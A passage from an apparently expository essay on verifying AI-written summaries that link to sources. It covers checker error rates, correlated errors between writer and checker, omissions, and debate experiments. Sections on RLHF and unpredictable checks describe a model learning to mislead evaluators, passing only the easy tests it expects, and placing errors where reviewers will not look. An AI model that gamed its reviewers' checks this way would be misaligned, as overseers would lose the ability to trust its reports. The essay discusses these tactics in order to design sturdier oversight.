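In November 2026 the best systems scored about 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes one of them, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells. The system asks several models questions about each claim and combines their answers by a fixed rule. Across eleven datasets with 29,320 claims, it accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. On claims from Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit of search engines, it caught 69% of the unsupported ones. On one set of questions written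 by experts, every leading system scored only about 60%.

The labels may account for part of the shortfall, since people also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) mentions a comparison of fact-checkers on 14 benchmarks in which ambiguous labels substantially changed the ranking.

A checker with these error rates would be a poor replacement for a reviewer but very useful for choosing which claims to review. In the report with 2 wrong claims in 100, it would flag about 18 of the 98 correct claims and, on average, 1.5 of the wrong ones, so only about one in thirteen flagged claims would be wrong. But a reviewer who checked 18 flagged claims would have about a 90% chance of including at least one wrong claim, compared with 33% for a random sample of the same size. With 13 checks, the chance would be nearly 80%, compared with 24%. This assumes that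 the average rates carry over to the report and that the checker misses the two errors independently.

False flags still waste an expert's time and teach people to ignore the checker, as Hobbs and Hinson point out. The strictest judge in the test by Leung and colleagues would produce about 46 false flags in the same report, more than twice as many as the reviewer can read in ten minutes.

### Setting the threshold

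Many checkers produce a score, and someone has to decide how low a score triggers a flag. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers about scientific papers. The share of citations that each checker flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. They also compared three of the checkers in pairs, and when one flagged a citation, the other accepted it 60% to 80% of the time.

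Much of this difference comes from how strict the checkers are. The strictest checker accepted 25% of the claims that people had labeled as supported, while the most lenient accepted 90%. When Goo and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that three of the checkers caught the same share of errors, those three were about equally good.

A team can set the threshold from examples that people have already labelled as unsupported. It sorts their scores from lowest to highest and, to catch at least a share 1 − α of future errors, places the threshold at this position in the list:

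position = (number of examples + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 25 examples and a target of 90%, the calculation is 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, which rounds up to 24, so the threshold is the 24th score. The checker flags every claim that scores at or below that threshold.

This guarantees the catch rate, averaged over possible sets of examples, only if future errors resemble those examples. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold with easy cases, in which the cited passage came from the wrong part of the right paper. The rule caught 90% of similar errors but only 37% of harder ones, in which the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. A firm should therefore set the threshold with mistakes from its own summaries, and the random checks described above are a good way to collect them.

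### Errors the checker shares with the writer

The 90% estimate also depends on the writer's errors being no harder for the checker to catch than the errors in the benchmark. This is doubtful if the checker misreads sources in the same way as the writer. A model that takes "the trial was not stopped early" to mean that it was stopped early may write the wrong claim and then approve it as the checker.

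Qian and colleagues compared three checkers on answers written by a small version of Llama 3. Citation recall was 85% with the entailment model, 83% with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and 76% when Llama checked its own answers. The lower figure could mean that Llama repeated its own mistakes, or just that it was a weaker checker.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these explanations better, though only for questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from itself and from the others, without being told which model wrote them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, even after the study adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were.

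Using another company's model may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

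Adding more judges runs into the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges err on the same items and converted the result into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.206, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. These judges chose the better of two responses, so the figures could differ for citation checks.

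Even a different kind of checker may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a decision model, which picks from fixed answers instead of writing text. The language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors. On a sample of the leaderboard's claims, the combined system of Hobbs and Hinson scored 80.0%, and the strictest of its three models scored 79.6% on its own.

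The practical remedy is to reserve a few checks for randomly chosen claims that the checking software has not flagged. Without these checks, a team can't tell a good summary from one whose errors the software misses because it makes the same mistakes. They will seldom find an error in a single report, so the team has to pool the results across reports.

### Writers trained on approval

The errors discussed so far were accidents unrelated to what the reviewer does, but training can connect the two. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to produce answers that get high ratings from people, or from software that imitates their ratings. If people approve some wrong answers, training rewards the model for producing more of them.

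Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes a model harder to evaluate. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. These evaluators could see the passage and an argument for the answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

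The table shows the change in overall approval and the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in overall approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

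The answers became hardly more correct. The evaluators made an effort, since they used the full three minutes on passages and spent slightly longer on programs after training than before.

Some of the arguments contained invented quotations and statistics, and one evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Software that copies quotes from the source would have prevented these inventions, but not another tactic that Wen and colleagues describe, in which the model picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer.

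The programming result is closest to a spot check. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in their collection. After this training, its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas before it they typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every evaluator's test but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

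These numbers are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They did not rerun every experiment, so the other results are unconfirmed rather than refuted. They still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

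The study is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads reviewers. The programming experiment still illustrates a simpler mechanism, in which a model is rewarded for passing two easy tests and its remaining errors end up where those tests don't check. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

### Checks the writer can't predict

If reviewers always check a summary's figures but never its statements about causes, and a developer trains the model on their approval, the training penalises wrong figures but not wrong causal claims. Over time the figures improve and spot checks find no errors. The reviewers become more confident in the summaries, even though the causal claims in them are no better than before.

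In the extreme case, the writer can identify exactly which 13 claims the reviewer will check. It can make those correct and put both errors among the other 87, so the chance of checking a wrong claim drops from 24% to zero. If the reviewer draws 13 claims at random after the report is final, moving the errors doesn't change that chance, because every pair of claims has the same 24% chance of including at least one that is checked.

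The reviewer, or software that the writer doesn't control, should draw the sample of claims after the report is final. If the draw takes place before the model writes, the list of claims to check could end up in a file that the model reads. If the model can revise the report after the draw, it can correct the chosen claims and leave the rest unchanged. A tool that both writes the summary and suggests which claims to verify can steer the reviewer towards its best-supported claims.

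A reviewer can combine targeted checks with random sampling, as long as every claim keeps some chance of selection. For example, they can check all the doses and draw a few other claims at random. The writer then can't assume that any part of the report will go unchecked.

Random selection doesn't protect against padding. Suppose a report has 100 claims, two of them wrong. If the writer adds 100 true but trivial claims, a random sample of 13 will include an error only 13% of the time. Reviewers can counter this by removing trivial claims from the list before drawing the sample.

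It also doesn't make an error easier to recognise. A writer that can't predict which claim the reviewer will open can still learn to attach a convincing passage to every claim, which lowers d for all of them. The evaluators in the programming experiment chose their tests after the model had written its program, but the tests were still predictable because people tend to try simple inputs. A computer can generate inputs that people wouldn't think of. In the online shop example, random orders of different sizes would almost certainly have exposed the rounding error.

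## What the links leave out

The sixth premise is that nothing important is missing from the summary. Suppose a chemical plant logs 400 incidents in a year, and a model condenses the log into a safety report of 20 claims with links to 60 of the entries. One claim is that six workers cut their hands before the plant replaced its worn gloves. All 20 claims are true, and the log supports each of them. But the report omits entry 212, which records that a valve failed and released chlorine, putting two workers in hospital.

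A summary of research can mislead in the same way. Suppose it says that a breathing exercise lowered blood pressure in a trial of 40 people, and it links to the trial's paper, which does report that result. Three larger teams later repeated the experiment and found no effect, but the summary doesn't cite them. This omission is harder to catch than the missing incident. A reviewer could find entry 212 by reading the whole log, but couldn't find the later results by reading the whole paper, because they are in other papers.

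A reviewer who spot-checks the safety report samples only the claims it contains. Entry 212 isn't among them, so the reviewer has no chance of finding it, whether they check 13 claims or all 20. As Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, "missing information leaves no output span to inspect". Training the AI on reviewers' approval could make the problem worse, because reviewers who check only the claims in a report never penalise an omission.

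### How often summaries omit what matters

Most of the measurements come from medicine. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), emergency doctors compared 100 GPT-4 summaries with the original notes. They found relevant omissions in 47% and invented information in 42%. The 42% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because in 15 cases GPT-4 had filled a gap where identifying details had been removed. Most errors were fairly harmless, but two of the three most serious were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke alert, and another left out the patient's eye pressure measurement.

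In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected ten doctors' comments on 147 summaries of patients' charts. The doctors reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One summary didn't mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. The doctors chose whether to comment, so the true number of either error could be higher.

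Both studies used versions of GPT-4 from 2023. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial products that write notes from medical consultations. Most of the testing took place in August 2026. One AI model searched 565 notes for errors. That model and one from another company then each tried to refute the errors rated important in the search. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes, made up of 15.4% with an omission and 15.9% with only other kinds of error.

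The most lopsided result comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which compared AI answers about cancer research papers with experts' answers.

| Source of the figures | What the AI wrote | Omissions | Invented or wrong content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Emergency summaries | 47% of summaries | 42% invented, 10% inaccurate |
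| Kahl and colleagues | Chart summaries | 46 comments | 5 comments |
| Fox and colleagues | Consultation notes | 15.4% of notes | At least 15.9% of notes |
| *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* | Answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 0 |
| *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* | Answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 2 |

Most of the omissions in the Gemini answers were minor, except on questions about method, where the answers often left out the sample size or possible errors in the paper. A reader needs those details to judge how far to trust a study.

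The problem extends beyond medicine. Legal opinions are harder to condense because the important parts are scattered. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) used Canadian cases in which the issues, reasons and conclusions took up less than 8% of the text. They split the important arguments into single facts and had a language model check whether each fact appeared in the summary. The best of eight small open models covered 72.5% of the facts, and the worst covered 53.9%. Human-written summaries covered 98.2%. On computer graphics papers, the best model covered about 80%, nearly as much as people did. Larger models may do better. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports that gaps in coverage can be an even bigger problem in legal summaries than unfaithful claims.

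All of these figures depend on someone's view of what is important. A summary has to leave out most of its source. Doctors who rated AI summaries of phone calls between hospitals often praised them for filtering out unimportant details, but also noticed that useful ones were missing. The expert answers about cancer papers were incomplete too. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 51 points that the papers supported but the experts had not mentioned. The figures depend just as much on how strict the review is. When Fox and colleagues gave one reviewing model lenient instructions instead of strict ones, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

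Omissions are also hard to compare with unsupported claims because the two rates are percentages of different totals. Fox and colleagues mention a study in which 50 doctors found that 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes contained invented content and that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts were omitted. A transcript is usually much longer than its note, so the ratio of omissions to inventions per consultation is probably higher than the ratio of the two percentages.

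### When an advocate chooses the quotations

Omission does the most harm when it is one-sided, because a writer can then mislead a reader with accurate quotations. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* with judges who had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story they couldn't read. In one version of the test, the judges questioned a single advocate who had read the story and could show them short quotations, marked as verbatim. This advocate argued for the wrong answer half the time. In the other version, two advocates argued for opposite answers.

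*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with AI advocates. Software checked the advocates' quotations against the story. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

| Experiment | Advocates | Judges | One advocate | Two opposing advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
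| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language models | 54% | 76% |

Human advocates who argued alone for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, although every marked quotation was real. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with a lone human advocate, the advocate was dishonest and the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of them. Judges did better with two opposing advocates than with a lone one, even though the pair's quotations revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%).

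GPT-4 is the exception in the table, probably because it was bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it argued alone for a wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time. This offers little reassurance because models are now better at arguing. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, AI judges became less accurate with one advocate but more accurate with two.

An opponent could help by showing the evidence for the other side or by rebutting bad arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) helps to separate these effects because, in one version of its test, two opposing advocates argued to an AI judge without answering each other. On easy questions, the judge's accuracy was 73.5% with one advocate, 82.2% with two separate ones and 82.5% with a debate, so nearly all the gain came from hearing both sides. On hard questions,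 the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so rebuttal may account for more of the gain.

In experiments with hurried readers, showing evidence from both sides also worked better without added arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and asked them to choose between two answers to a question about it. Extracts chosen to support each answer raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. When people also saw a written argument for each answer, accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower than with the extracts alone.

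Counter-arguments didn't help either. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with extracts alone and 72.2% when they also saw arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. They could look at the story themselves, so they depended less on the advocates than the judges in the later experiments did.

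A source-linked summary usually resembles the lone advocate, since each link leads to evidence for the claim beside it. This can cause trouble even when the writer doesn't intend to deceive. The experiments exaggerate the danger in one way, because, unlike the writer of an ordinary summary, their advocate is assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time.

### Links from the source back to the summary

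*Traceable Text*, the tool that links summaries to medical notes, also links the notes back to the summaries. Hovering over a passage in a note highlights the matching claim in the summary. Holding down a key highlights every passage with a matching claim, so the summary may have left out the passages that stay unhighlighted. Kambhamettu and colleagues hide this view by default to avoid overwhelming the reader. Their experiment tested hallucinations and comprehension, but not omissions.

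In the safety report, this view would highlight 60 entries and leave 340 plain, including the chlorine leak. If each entry has 50 words, reading the plain ones at the average pace for non-fiction takes 71 minutes, 13 minutes less than reading the whole log. Reverse links are much more useful for a one-page medical note, where a reader can quickly read the plain passages.

Highlighting linked entries can also give false reassurance. If the report stated the total number of incidents and linked that claim to all 400 entries, the whole log would be highlighted. If it stated that the plant had replaced a faulty valve and linked to entry 212, that entry would look covered even though the report left out the leak and the injuries recorded there. Highlighting only the words that a claim reflects would fix the second problem but not the first.

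### Sampling the source

A reviewer can also sample passages from the source and check whether each belonged in the summary. With 13 random entries from the log, the chance of drawing the chlorine leak is 13 in 400, or about 3%. Random sampling is more useful for estimating how often a tool omits things across many reports. To find a serious incident in this log, the reviewer would do better to sort it by severity, if it records severity, or search it for words such as "hospital".

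It helps to decide what belongs in the report before checking it for omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that two leading AI models barely agreed on which medical details were important. Their agreement score was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written guide, a different pair of models scored 0.66 on a different set of details. For the safety report, a suitable rule would be to include every incident that required hospital treatment.

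Software could then check every entry, but a general request to look for omissions works badly. Fox and colleagues removed facts from some medical notes and added or altered facts in others. They measured how often an AI judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the judges did so 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions. People may not share this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors.

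The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. A more cautious version flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions, so either would probably miss the chlorine leak too. Both also failed when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. In the safety report, a line in an appendix about "repairs after the chlorine release" might lead the checker to count the leak as included, although few readers would see it.

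*OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that learns what is important from clinicians' past summaries, then checks whether a new summary covers it. No one has to write a rule, but the tool copies past habits. If the plant's earlier reports had always left out hospital cases, a tool trained on them would treat such cases as unimportant.

The method of Karkehabadi and colleagues starts from a single fact. It changes that fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much less likely a language model then finds the same summary:

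change = average log-probability of the summary's tokens given the original source − the same average given the altered source

If the summary contains the fact, the change should be large. Given one summary that omitted a fact and one that included it, the method told them apart 76% to 83% of the time. Adjusting for the effect of harmless rewording lowered this to between 59% and 62%. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, and a reviewer who already suspected a chlorine leak could just search the report for "chlorine".

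### A second system that looks for contrary evidence

Based on the debate experiments, a reviewer could give a second AI system the whole log and ask it to quote the entries that most undermine the report. The reviewer would then have a few entries to read instead of 400. This is the most promising way to catch an omission like the chlorine leak, because a system looking for the worst incident doesn't need to know what kind of incident it is. The system should show the entries before any argument, because the arguments added little for hurried readers.

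The second system must have its own access to the source. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn that reviewing agents often work from the same evidence as the writer, so they confirm that the report is consistent and miss earlier mistakes. A reviewing agent with only the 60 linked entries would not see entry 212. For the breathing exercise, even the full text of every cited paper isn't enough, so the system also has to search for later trials.

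A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that nothing is missing. In 46% of judges' mistakes in debates between people, the honest advocate had failed to use important evidence from the story. A second model may also miss the same things the writer missed. But a system told to find fault will nearly always find something, so the reviewer still has to decide whether what it found matters.

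### The Auditable Autonomous Research standard

Rasheed and colleagues also propose the Auditable Autonomous Research standard, a set of measures for AI research reports. It requires a record of the reasoning that connects each claim to its sources. The table defines the standard's four measures and applies them to the safety report.

| Measure | Definition | Result for the safety report |
|---|---|---|
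| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to a source / all claims | 20/20 = 100% |
| Provenance soundness | Pairs of a claim and a cited source in which the source supports the claim / all such pairs | High, but below 100% |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report discloses / all conflicts between its sources | Undefined, since no entries conflict |
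| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim | About 1 |

The report scores well on every measure that applies, and leaving out the leak does not lower its scores, though the omission is serious. It does lose some provenance soundness for its claim that six workers cut their hands. The claim is good, but the measure scores each source separately, and no single entry shows six cuts.

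Contradiction transparency would be more useful for checking the summary of blood pressure research. If the model had retrieved the three failed replications and left them out, they would count as undisclosed conflicts. But the measure covers only retrieved sources, so it would miss the replications if the model never retrieved them.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the standard with a constructed example of three claims and four sources, but they don't report testing it on real reports or measuring audit effort. They suggest estimating that effort automatically from the number of steps and sources behind a claim. This could be a poor guide, because a claim with one short source can still be slow to verify if the source is as technical as the medical note about the heart sound.
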